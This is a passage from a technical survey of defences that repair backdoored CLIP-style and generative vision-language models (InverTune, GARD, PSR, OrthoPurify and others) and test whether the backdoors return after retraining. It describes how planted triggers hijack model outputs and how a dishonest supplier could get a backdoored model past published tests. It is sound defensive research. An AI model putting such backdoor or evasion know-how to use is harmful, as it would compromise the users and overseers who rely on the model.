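5L_{\text{align}}+0.5\left\lVert\frac{f(\tilde x)}{\lVert f(\tilde x)\rVert}-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\right\rVert_2+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde x,x)\big)+0.01\lVert m\rVert_1
$$

L_align is a contrastive loss that pulls the triggered image towards the target's text and away from the other labels. The second term limits how far the embedding f moves, so the search favours triggers that reach the target with the smallest shift in embedding. SSIM measures how similar two images look, and the last term keeps the mask small. The recovered triggers had ASRs between 75.58% and 90.81%, compared with 80.13% to 98.36% for the attackers' original triggers.

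In the third stage, InverTune runs a batch of 64 images through the model with and without the recovered trigger. It selects the layers whose average activations change unusually much, and sorts the neurons of each selected layer into two clusters according to the size of the change. It then trains only the more strongly affected cluster, for 200 steps, with the loss

$$
\sum_{i\in\text{critical}}\big(a_i^{\text{clean}}-a_i^{\text{trig}}\big)^2+\beta\big(\mathrm{sim}(x,y)-\mathrm{sim}_0(x,y)\big)^2
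$$

The first term makes each critical neuron's activation (a) the same with and without the trigger. The second keeps the similarity between an image and its label close to sim₀, its value before the repair. With β at zero, CA fell to 0.12%, presumably because activations that don't depend on the image can also satisfy the first term. A β of 0.5 gave a CA of 55.25% and an ASR of 0.49%, while a β of 1.0 gave 56.38% and 5.86%.

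Across six attacks on a ResNet-50 encoder, the ASR after repair was at most 1.02%, and CA was between 53.50% and 56.12%. The recovered trigger was essential to the low ASR. When the third stage used the perturbation from the first stage instead, the dual-embedding BadCLIP backdoor still had an ASR of 54.33%.

### When InverTune names the wrong target

The later stages depend on the first, so *InverTune* also reports repairs of the mushroom model using deliberately wrong labels. "Agaric" worked almost as well as the true target, leaving an ASR of 0.97%. The ASR was 49.38% with "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, and 78.88% with "bee". CA was slightly higher with each wrong label than with the right one, so a defender could not have detected the mistake from CA.

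The candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet class names. If an attacker chooses a target that isn't on the list, the repair needs the list to contain a closely related name, such as "agaric" for "mushroom". The paper argues that 1,000 varied classes will usually include one, but a brand name or a particular person may well have no close match.

Wang and colleagues, who designed GARD, found a failure that doesn't depend on the list. They built a dual-embedding BadCLIP model with "banana" as its target, and InverTune identified the target correctly. When they replaced the optimised patch with an optimised pattern spread over the whole image and changed nothing else, InverTune identified "screen" instead, which accounted for 72.95% of the predictions, and the repair left an ASR of 72.62%. When they supplied "banana" as the target, the ASR fell to 3.45%. CA was 54.59% with either label. These two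 runs differed only in the label, so the wrong label caused the failure.

They attribute this to the visible patch that InverTune uses as its perturbation in the first stage. A patch tends to find weaknesses that other patches exploit, but a distributed trigger may rely on a different one. The result was similar for BadVision, whose trigger also covers the whole image. InverTune identified "maraca" as the target, and the true target ranked only seventh among the predictions.

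A distributed trigger doesn't always defeat the first stage. InverTune identified the correct target for Blended and SIG, whose triggers also cover the whole image, and for WaNet. Those attacks used a fixed pattern or distortion, whereas BadVision and the modified BadCLIP attack optimised their triggers against the model. That difference may matter as much as the trigger's shape, but neither paper tests the two separately.

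### GARD: repair without a target

GARD avoids naming a target by looking for any change that moves an image's embedding a long way. For each trusted image it makes two altered versions. The first adds a faint pattern δ to the whole image:

$$
\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\big[1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\big]
$$

The second replaces a square of 32 × 32 pixels at the centre of the image with a patch, chosen to maximise the same distance. Each search takes six steps. GARD then trains the model to give both versions the embedding of the original:

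$$
L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8L_g+0.8L_p,\qquad L_q=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x_i^{q}),\mathrm{sg}[f(x_i)]\big)\Big]
$$

Here B is the number of images in the batch, and q stands for g, the faint pattern, or p, the patch. The symbol sg means that training treats the clean image's embedding as fixed. Without it, the model could also lower the loss by moving that embedding towards the altered image's. GARD makes new altered versions as the model changes, so the search keeps finding the remaining weaknesses. This may be why adversarial changes work here when InverTune's single fixed perturbation did not, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

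An experiment on 256 images supports using two versions. In a BadVision model, the faint pattern raised the average probability of the attacker's target by 30.61 points, while the patch raised it by 0.03. In a dual-embedding BadCLIP model, the patch raised it by 3.43 points and the faint pattern by 0.11. The search exposed the BadCLIP backdoor using a patch that differed in size and position from the attacker's trigger, a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner.

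Removing parts of the loss shows the same division.

| Loss used in training | Dual-embedding BadCLIP: CA | ASR | BadVision: CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 60.58% | 99.94% | 61.30% | 99.56% |
| CLIP loss only | 62.66% | 99.90% | 63.39% | 73.87% |
| CLIP loss and patch | 62.23% | 0.31% | 62.79% | 36.63% |
| CLIP loss and faint pattern | 61.95% | 99.84% | 60.67% | 0.97% |
| All three | 61.01% | 0.82% | 60.39% | 0.63% |

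Leaving out the patch makes GARD useless against the patch trigger, and leaving out the faint pattern makes it unreliable against the distributed trigger. A third kind of trigger could therefore get past both. The tests cover patches, blended patterns, stripes and optimised noise, but not WaNet's distortion, which can change pixels by much more than 8 out of 255.

The patch also has to be large enough. For dual-embedding BadCLIP, a 16 × 16 pixel patch left an ASR of 6.64%, while a 24 × 24 patch left 0.53%. The faint pattern's strength mattered less, and BadVision's ASR was below 1% at every limit from 2/255 to 16/255.

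A trigger can still affect a repaired model's embeddings even when the ASR is low. The repair raised the average cosine similarity between images with the dual-embedding BadCLIP trigger and the same images without it from 0.309 to 0.993. For BadVision, the similarity rose only from 0.548 to 0.817, so the trigger still moves the embedding, though no longer strongly enough towards the target to change the answer.

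### How the repairs compare

Wang and colleagues used five methods to repair the same backdoored ViT-B/32 models. One of the attacks, BadEncoder, trains the image encoder to give triggered images the embedding of a chosen picture. The trusted sets ranged from GARD's 20,000 images to the 500,000 image-caption pairs that fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR used. The average CA in the table covers all six models.

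| Repair | Average CA | BadNets ASR | Blended ASR | SIG ASR | BadEncoder ASR | Dual-embedding BadCLIP ASR | BadVision ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 99.92% | 99.86% | 99.55% | 99.38% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.6% | 44.09% | 75.71% | 22.81% | 0.12% | 89.61% | 38.14% |
| CleanCLIP | 55.0% | 31.46% | 0.12% | 7.96% | 0.04% | 77.48% | 18.35% |
| PAR | 53.0% | 41.16% | 0.08% | 43.16% | 0.07% | 19.59% | 11.81% |
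| InverTune | 58.0% | 6.10% | 1.98% | 9.91% | 0.49% | 4.70% | 55.70% |
| GARD | 59.9% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.88% | 0.05% | 0.82% | 0.63% |

GARD had both the highest average CA and the lowest ASR on five of the six attacks. It was also the fastest, at 43 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 93 for InverTune and 215 for CleanCLIP. Its lead was smaller on a ResNet-50 encoder, where PAR kept every ASR at or below 2.50% and GARD's main advantage was a CA four to five points higher.

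The methods had different data, so Wang and colleagues ran the other four again with GARD's 20,000 ImageNet images.

| ASR after repair with the same 20,000 images | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.73% | 99.79% | 97.95% | 7.91% | 0.10% |
| Blended | 90.11% | 33.40% | 0.11% | 2.59% | 0.01% |
| SIG | 93.22% | 90.95% | 80.07% | 9.63% | 0.88% |
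| BadEncoder | 5.01% | 1.01% | 25.71% | 7.12% | 0.05% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 99.91% | 99.92% | 99.86% | 4.19% | 0.82% |
| BadVision | 82.89% | 80.79% | 77.71% | 52.16% | 0.63% |

Fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR left ASRs above 77% for BadNets, dual-embedding BadCLIP and BadVision, and above 80% for SIG. A defender with 20,000 images should not rely on them as they stand. Why they failed is less clear, because the rerun changed the kind of data as well as the amount, replacing varied captions with "a photo of a" and a class name. If the schedule stayed at ten passes in batches of 64, the rerun also cut the number of weight updates from about 78,000 to about 3,000. It reports only ASR, so we can't tell whether the three methods could have used stronger settings without losing too much CA.

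All these figures come from Wang and colleagues, who designed GARD, and some differ from those in *InverTune*. Both groups tested PAR on a ViT-B/32 model with dual-embedding BadCLIP and 500,000 clean pairs, but *InverTune* reports an ASR of 76.37% and Wang and colleagues report 19.59%. For the InverTune method, they report 0.17% and 4.70% respectively. Results can also vary between runs by the same group. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 images left BadVision's ASR at 82.89% in the rerun, while GARD with only its CLIP loss, which looks like the same training, left it at 73.87%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.82% and 99.9% is too large to be noise.

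A repair that works for classification may not work for other tasks. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a triggered image retrieved text about the target from a collection of captions. PAR cut the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP to 19.59% in classification but left it at 99.34% in retrieval. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since *InverTune* counts a retrieval attack as successful if target text appears anywhere in the top ten, and GARD's tests may do the same. GARD left a retrieval ASR of 1.88%, but it lowered the SIG model's accuracy in ordinary retrieval from 81.12% to 73.45%, a loss one would not expect from its classification accuracy of 57.61%.

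### Training a small addition

RVPT freezes CLIP's weights and trains extra inputs to its image encoder, which amount to only 0.27% of the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues argue that CLIP is easy to attack because it encodes many details of a picture that a given task doesn't need, including triggers. RVPT therefore trains the inputs with two losses. A classification loss on labelled images keeps the features that predict the right class, while a repelling loss pushes the features in the deeper layers away from those of the original model. Because the classification loss doesn't preserve details that don't help the task, the repelling loss can change them. On ImageNet, RVPT cut the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP from 89.70% to 2.76%.

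Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), from *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025), trains only the text prompts. It first reconstructs a trigger. It then replaces the fixed words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, a separate set for each class, and adjusts them until triggered images match their correct class. This changes the text embeddings of the class labels but not the image embeddings.

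Both methods suit a defender who will use the model for one fixed task, but they leave the backdoor in the encoder, so removing the additions restores the original backdoored model. With CBPT, a triggered stop sign keeps the embedding that the attacker gave it, so a new label written in ordinary words could match it again. CBPT also doesn't protect a system that compares images with each other, because such a system uses no labels. RVPT does change the images' embeddings, but its additions fit one task, and Zhang and colleagues found that CA suffered when they used them on another. Unlearning CLIP-Inspector's pattern has a similar limit, because it trains only the prompt network and leaves any backdoor in the encoders' weights.

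The limit matters most when someone reuses the encoder in another model. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used model that answers questions about pictures, processes them with a CLIP image encoder. A developer who built such a model on an encoder repaired for one task would probably leave out the additions made in the repair, so the new model would inherit the backdoor.

### Generative models and the clean base

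In a generative vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts them into input for a language model, which writes the answer. To adapt such a model to a new task, suppliers often train only the projector. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) study backdoors planted during this step. In both papers, the trigger makes the model write "you have been hacked lol", and the ASR is the share of triggered images whose answers contain this phrase.

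Both methods require the base model's projector as it was before the supplier adapted it, whereas the repairs described so far need only the suspect model and trusted data. This requirement is reasonable when the supplier started from a public model such as LLaVA, because the defender can download the original. The defender can't use these methods when the supplier trained its own base model or won't say which one it started from, and they offer no protection if the base model already had a backdoor.

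A defender who has the original projector could put it back. This removes any backdoor in the projector, but also everything else the supplier's training added to it. Liu and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Restoring the whole projector reduced the ASR to zero but lowered the CIDEr score to 68.84. Their selective repair kept the score between 123 and 126 on the same four models. Both methods therefore try to restore only the part of the projector that carries the backdoor.

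### Restoring selected channels

Liu and colleagues call their method Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR). It looks for output channels of the projector that are unusually sensitive to small changes, much as Adversarial Neuron Pruning does in classifiers. Each channel's output u gets a score θ between 0 and 1 and a small disturbance δ:

$$
\tilde u=u\,\theta\,(1+\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le 0.016
$$

PSR repeatedly finds the disturbances that most increase the model's errors on 256 clean examples, then adjusts the channel scores to reduce those errors. A small penalty pushes all scores down, so only channels that the task needs and that tolerate disturbance keep a high score. After 1,000 rounds, PSR replaces the weights of the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer with those from the original projector.

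Copying works better than pruning. When Liu and colleagues pruned the same channels by setting them to zero, the backdoors disappeared completely, but the BadNets model's CIDEr score fell to 107.89, compared with 124.42 after copying.

They tested six attacks on two models and two tasks, writing captions and answering questions. Four of the attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, and one that generates a different faint pattern for each image. The other two were designed for generative models. TrojVLM inserts the phrase into an otherwise normal caption, and VLOOD can plant a backdoor using pictures unrelated to the task. The table shows the ASR averaged over the six attacks. In the last three rows, the repair copied the same number of channels from the original projector but chose them differently. "Largest weights" is the rule from Channel-Lipschitz pruning.

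| Repair | LLaVA captions | Qwen3-VL captions | LLaVA questions | Qwen3-VL questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 48.9% | 48.1% | 56.2% | 77.4% |
| Random channels | 12.9% | 41.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Channels with the largest weights | 3.0% | 26.4% | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| PSR | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

PSR kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 1.70%. Much of the improvement comes from the original weights, however, since restoring channels at random already removed most of the backdoor in three of the four columns. PSR's scores matter most for captions on Qwen3-VL, whose projector has several modules at different depths of the language model. Repairing only one of the two groups of layers in those modules left ASRs between 31% and 98%, so the backdoor was spread over both groups.

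PSR usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't undo other damage from the attack. VLOOD had already reduced LLaVA's question-answering accuracy to 41.60%, compared with about 74% for the other backdoored models, and PSR reduced it further to 26.57%.

### Removing hijacked directions

OrthoPurify, by Yang and colleagues, compares the supplier's changes with those that honest training would have made. For each weight matrix in the projector, it subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones to get the update ΔW. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the ten input directions along which ΔW changed the layer most.

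Because the defender has no clean model to compare with, OrthoPurify makes a rough one by training the original projector for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is far too little training to learn the task, but Yang and colleagues found that the main directions of the update settle almost at once. After two steps, the suspicious directions found with the rough model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

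If the columns of V_b are the suspect model's ten directions and those of V_c are the rough model's, the decomposition

$$
V_b^{\top}V_c=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top}
$$

gives the angles θ between the two sets. Take a simpler case with two directions each. Suppose honest training changes a layer along the first and second axes, while the suspect update runs along the first and third. The cosines are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. The models share the first axis, and only the suspect one uses the third. OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked. It collects these directions in a matrix D and removes them:

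$$
W_{\text{new}}=W_b-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}
$$

For any direction d in D, this gives W_new d = W_b d − ΔW d, the output the original weights would have produced. OrthoPurify is thus a partial restoration like PSR, but it restores the layer's response to a few input directions rather than some of its output channels.

Yang and colleagues tested the same two models, the same tasks and the same six kinds of attack. After repair, the attack success rate was 0% in all 24 cases. Each case used 512 test images, so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. One repair took 46 seconds.

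The choice of directions matters more than the choice of channels did in PSR. In the BadNets model, OrthoPurify removed three of the ten directions it examined. Removing three at random left an average ASR of 70.7%, and removing the three closest to honest training left 83.79%. When OrthoPurify examined only three directions instead of ten, several backdoors kept a high ASR. Yang and colleagues advise examining fewer if accuracy on clean data drops, but a defender who does so can't tell whether the backdoor has survived.

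LLaVA's captions were as good or better after the repair in five of the six cases. Its accuracy in answering questions fell from 70.18% to 61.39% with the VLOOD backdoor and from 71.03% to 66.93% with no backdoor. When the 64 trusted examples came from a different photo collection, the repair still removed the BadNets backdoor, but the CIDEr score for caption quality was 111.80 instead of 125.85.

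The caption results on Qwen3-VL are weak evidence that OrthoPurify keeps what the supplier's training added. After OrthoPurify, the CIDEr scores for five of the attacks were between 65 and 74, and for VLOOD, which had damaged the model, it was 25. Liu and colleagues measured 68.84 for Qwen3-VL with its original projector. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, adaptation seems to have improved the captions very little, so restoring the whole original projector would probably have worked about as well. The results on LLaVA and on question answering are better evidence that the method preserves the supplier's training.

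Neither paper compares its method with the other's, and the results for their shared baseline conflict. After LLaVA was fine-tuned on clean captions, the WaNet backdoor had an ASR of 0.00% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 96.29% in Yang and colleagues', although the papers share two authors. The strength of the attack and the details of the training evidently affect the results a great deal, and no independent group has yet run both repairs on the same models.

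There is some evidence that OrthoPurify works on backdoors outside the projector. It removed BadNets and TrojVLM from LLaVA models in which the attacker had trained all seven billion parameters. When the attacker had planted BadVision only in the CLIP encoder, OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues tested PSR only on backdoors in the projector, so a defender who doesn't know which part the attacker changed has more reason to use OrthoPurify. To do so, they need the original weights of every part they want to repair.

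## Checking whether a repair removed the backdoor

Researchers measured almost every attack success rate (ASR) given so far for a repaired model with the attacker's own trigger. A defender doesn't have that trigger, so they can't measure the ASR and have to judge the repair by indirect signs. Even an ASR near zero doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because a little further training sometimes restores it.

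### What the defender can measure

The quickest check is to test the repaired model on the trigger that the defender recovered before the repair. If the trigger still works, the repair has failed, but if it no longer works, that is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially when the repair trained the model to ignore that same trigger.

A better check is to repeat the detection test with new random starts and trusted images that were not used in the repair. The defender should search for a fresh trigger for every class, in case the first test identified the wrong target. Suppose the smallest mask for "speed limit" had size 15 before the repair, while the other classes needed about 70. If the new search finds a smallest mask of size 68 for "speed limit", the earlier shortcut is gone, but if it finds one of size 25, the repair has only weakened the shortcut.

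The repeated test can miss the same kinds of backdoor as the first one, so the defender should again combine methods that make different assumptions about the trigger.

Clean accuracy (CA) for each class shows how much the repair hurt performance on clean images, but not whether it removed the backdoor. An average can hide a large drop in one class, but per-class figures are imprecise. With 100 held-out images of a class, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

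### How quickly repaired models relearn a backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), the group that developed Feature Shift Tuning, asked whether a low ASR means that a repair has removed the backdoor. They trained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the attacker's trigger and the target label. A model whose backdoor had really been removed should learn it no faster than a model that never had it.

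Researchers tested five repairs against four attacks, and compared the repaired models with a never-poisoned model and a model repaired using the attacker's real trigger. The table shows results for a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Model | Average ASR before retraining | BadNets ASR after | Blended ASR after | SSBA ASR after | Label-Consistent ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
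| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

All five repairs looked successful before the retraining. After Feature Shift Tuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was as low as the never-poisoned model's, yet retraining brought the backdoors back almost completely. The ASR after a repair is therefore a poor predictor of how easily the backdoor will return.

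BTI-DBF unlearns a recovered trigger, so its results also show the effect of using an imperfect substitute for the real one. Unlearning the recovered triggers and unlearning the real ones gave almost the same attack success rate (ASR) at first. After retraining, the average ASR was 92% with the recovered triggers and 2% with the real ones.

The backdoors didn't always return. On a larger network, DenseNet-161, the Label-Consistent backdoor reached only 12.23% after FT-SAM, compared with 4.44% in the never-poisoned model. But most combinations of repair and attack ended far above the never-poisoned model.

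Relearning matters most when someone will train the repaired model further on data that an attacker could access. It is less of a threat if the operator freezes the weights after the repair.

### The path back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

$$
W(t)=(1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,W_{\text{repaired}}
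$$

A weight that is 2.0 in the backdoored model and 1.0 in the repaired one becomes 1.6 at t = 0.4. Measuring the ASR at many values of t shows how far one can move from the repaired model towards the backdoored one before the backdoor works again.

With the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the real-trigger repair, it stayed at or below 2% until that share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, when a few training steps can still restore the backdoor.

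A straight line is only one route between two models, and retraining need not follow it. The better evidence is what happened when the researchers designed a repair to move further along that line. Their method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), trains on clean images and on images with triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. It minimises

$$
\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(f\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2};x\right),y\right)\right]
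$$

where W₀ stands for the backdoored weights and W for the current ones. At each step, PAM moves a copy of the current weights a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so the model makes errors that training can correct even after the trigger has stopped working at W. FT-SAM also computes gradients at shifted weights, but it doesn't aim the shift at the backdoored model.

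For the models in the table, the attack success rate averaged 2.24% after repair with PAM and 4.55% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 7.48% after retraining, and the repair had lowered clean accuracy from 73.10% to 68.23%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about two points.

Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that CA stays above a limit such as 92%, and report that values above 0.3 gave similar results.

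### BI-BAU and harder attacks

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran the relearning test on earlier repairs and on their own method, BI-BAU, which unlearns perturbations that imitate the backdoor. They used ten attacks, including clean-label ones and two designed to evade defences. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 classifiers, and the BI-BAU row is for the version that doesn't need to know the target class.

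| Repair | CIFAR-10: ASR after repair | CIFAR-10: ASR after retraining | Tiny ImageNet: ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 17.1% | 51.4% | 82.0% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 10.8% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 64.6% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 31.9% |

BI-BAU did best among the repairs a defender could use, but some backdoors still returned. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate after retraining was 96.72% for SIG and 66.68% for Narcissus.

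BI-BAU's extra loss terms affect the ASR far more after retraining than straight after repair. In a test on four attacks, the average ASR straight after repair was less than four points higher without the terms. After retraining, it was 65.67% without them and 5.50% with them.

There is less evidence on transformers. Zhu and colleagues put a classifier on top of CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and repaired it with BI-BAU. The average ASR was 5.40% after the repair and 19.30% after retraining, while CA fell from 95.17% to 87.11%. For the BadNets backdoor, ASR rose back to 54.98% after retraining. They report no other repair for this model, so the result doesn't show how BI-BAU compares with earlier methods on transformers.

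In tests on full CLIP models, retraining after CleanCLIP repair raised the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 42.70%. The ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP was still 92.12% after CleanCLIP, before any retraining. BI-BAU kept the ASR of both attacks low before and after retraining.

The two groups' results conflict for ordinary BadNets. Both tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate and retrained the repaired models with five triggered images. For models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Min and colleagues found an ASR of 100% after retraining, while Zhu and colleagues found 3.60%. For PAM, Min and colleagues found 1.47% and Zhu and colleagues found 58.10%. Neither paper explains the conflict, so one relearning test isn't enough to choose between two repairs.

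### Why the test needs a never-poisoned model

Any image classifier can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images. Min and colleagues retrained on only a few because ten BadNets images would have greatly raised the attack success rate (ASR) of their clean CIFAR-10 model too. A high ASR after retraining is evidence of a leftover backdoor only if a model first trained on clean data, then retrained in the same way, has a much lower ASR.

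Zhu and colleagues say that clean models resist their test, but their tables don't include a model that was never poisoned. Their reference is the model repaired with the real trigger. For Refool, the attack that imitates a reflection, this model reached 70.80% after retraining. Either the repair left part of the backdoor behind or Refool is easy to learn from a few images. A never-poisoned model would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

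*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows how much the timing and the choice of control matter. It studied backdoors in language models, not image models, and specifically in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that customise a model. After most of the repairs it tested, one epoch of training on five poisoned examples brought the ASR back to 91.7–100%.

A fresh adapter trained on the same examples was at 0% after one epoch and 100% after two. Measuring only after the second epoch would have shown no difference between a repaired adapter and a new one. An adapter that had first learned an honest task reached only 41.7% after two epochs, so it was a stricter control than the fresh one.

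For an image classifier, the best control is probably a never-poisoned model trained for the same task and then given the same repair, because the repair might change how quickly a model learns. Min and colleagues did not repair their clean model.

Tests that try to reactivate a backdoor without retraining also need a clean model as a control. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that slightly altered triggers often worked on repaired models when the originals no longer did. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the altered triggers had an attack success rate of 79.31% on repaired models and 61.72% on clean ones. Much of their success therefore came from ordinary models' vulnerability to small perturbations.

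The difference in attack success rate (ASR) between repaired and clean models is the better measure of what the backdoor contributed. It was about 9 percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 31 on Tiny ImageNet. For CLIP models repaired with CleanCLIP, altering the triggers raised the average ASR from 26.84% to 80.46%, but the comparison with clean models covers only classifiers, not CLIP.

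Min and colleagues also altered triggered images, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) on repaired models by an average of 66.13 percentage points but had little effect on clean models. The small effect on clean models is partly due to how they chose the alterations, since one criterion was that the alterations did not work on the model repaired with the real trigger.

### Traces inside the model

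Another approach is to look for the backdoor in the model's activations. Zhu, Liang and Wu propose the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares a repaired model with both the original backdoored model and a clean one. In each layer of the backdoored model, they find the neurons that the trigger affects most. They then measure how similarly those neurons respond to triggered images in the different models:

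$$
\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}
$$

Here N is the number of layers, and S is a model's similarity to the backdoored one in layer l, where 1 means identical. If the repaired model has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean one 0.4, the layer scores (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.67. The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0.

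Repaired classifiers kept high coefficients even when their ASR was close to zero. Coefficients were especially high after Feature Shift Tuning. Zhu, Liang and Wu think this is because the method mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layer. Coefficients were lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and Shared Adversarial Unlearning. For most attacks, altered triggers worked better on models with higher coefficients.

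A high coefficient doesn't prove that a working backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so it probably keeps many ordinary features that a separately trained clean model lacks, and these features would also raise the similarity.

The coefficient also agrees poorly with the relearning results for BI-BAU. Zhu and colleagues used a rescaled version on which a clean model scores about 0.12 and the backdoored one 0.88. BI-BAU and Shared Adversarial Unlearning both scored 0.18 for WaNet, but their ASRs after retraining were 12.80% and 96.10%, respectively. Adversarial Neuron Pruning scored 0.58, and its ASR after retraining was 6.90%. The coefficients and ASRs may come from different training runs, but on these figures a low coefficient does not guarantee that the backdoor will not return after retraining.

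A defender can't compute the coefficient, because it requires the real trigger and a clean model. A related measure for generative models needs neither. Yang and colleagues took the weight change along the directions that OrthoPurify treats as hijacked and measured how much of its squared size remained after each repair. In LLaVA, fine-tuning and three kinds of pruning left at least 93%, and some of these repairs increased it. OrthoPurify left at most 17%.

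OrthoPurify's low figure is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the method works by deleting the suspicious directions. The measure is more useful for checking a different repair, but even then a low figure doesn't rule out a remaining backdoor. When Yang and colleagues kept only the suspicious directions and discarded the rest of the weight change, the ASR was low, so the backdoor also relies on directions that clean training uses.

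### A sequence of checks

The defender should set aside some trusted images before the repair and use them only for checking. The defender should start with the quick checks, since a clear failure in any of them means the model needs another repair.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Try the trigger recovered before the repair | That the repair failed outright | A backdoor that responds to the real trigger but not to the recovered one |
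| Measure CA overall and for each class | Damage to the model's normal accuracy | Any backdoor |
| Search again for triggers, for every class and with more than one method | A shortcut that the repair left or only weakened | Triggers that none of the searches can represent |
| Compare the weights with the original base model, if available | Large leftover changes in suspicious directions | A backdoor already in the base model, or one that uses ordinary directions |
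| Run a relearning test on a copy, alongside a never-poisoned model | Remnants that let the backdoor return quickly | Remnants linked to a trigger that the test didn't use |

The relearning test is the hardest to carry out. The studies of image models used the attacker's trigger, but a defender would have to use a recovered one. The recovered trigger should come from a new search, because a repair that trained on the old one may have made it unusually hard to relearn. None of the published results covered here shows how well the test works with a recovered trigger.

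If no clean model is available, the defender could compare how quickly the copy learns the recovered trigger and an invented one of similar size and strength. If the copy learns the recovered trigger much faster, that would suggest that part of the backdoor remains, although some patterns are easier to learn even for a clean model. The defender should delete the copy afterwards, since the test may have given it a working backdoor.

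## Attackers who know the defence, and the limits theory sets

Most of the results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the defence being tested. A real attacker can read the published papers and often download the code. A dishonest supplier can also run a published test on its own models before delivering one. Suppose a test catches 95% of backdoored models, and the ones it misses depend on random variation in training. A supplier who trains and tests 20 backdoored models has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, which it can then deliver. The defender can make this harder by keeping the choice of tests and trusted images secret.

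The relevant test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Abad and colleagues list the lack of adaptive tests among the main gaps in the evaluation of backdoor defences. CLIP-Inspector, GARD, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR) and BI-BAU have each been tested this way by their own designers.

### Assumptions an attacker can break

Every method relies on some difference between backdoored and clean models, and an attacker who knows the difference can try to remove it.

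| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What happens when it is false |
|---|---|---|
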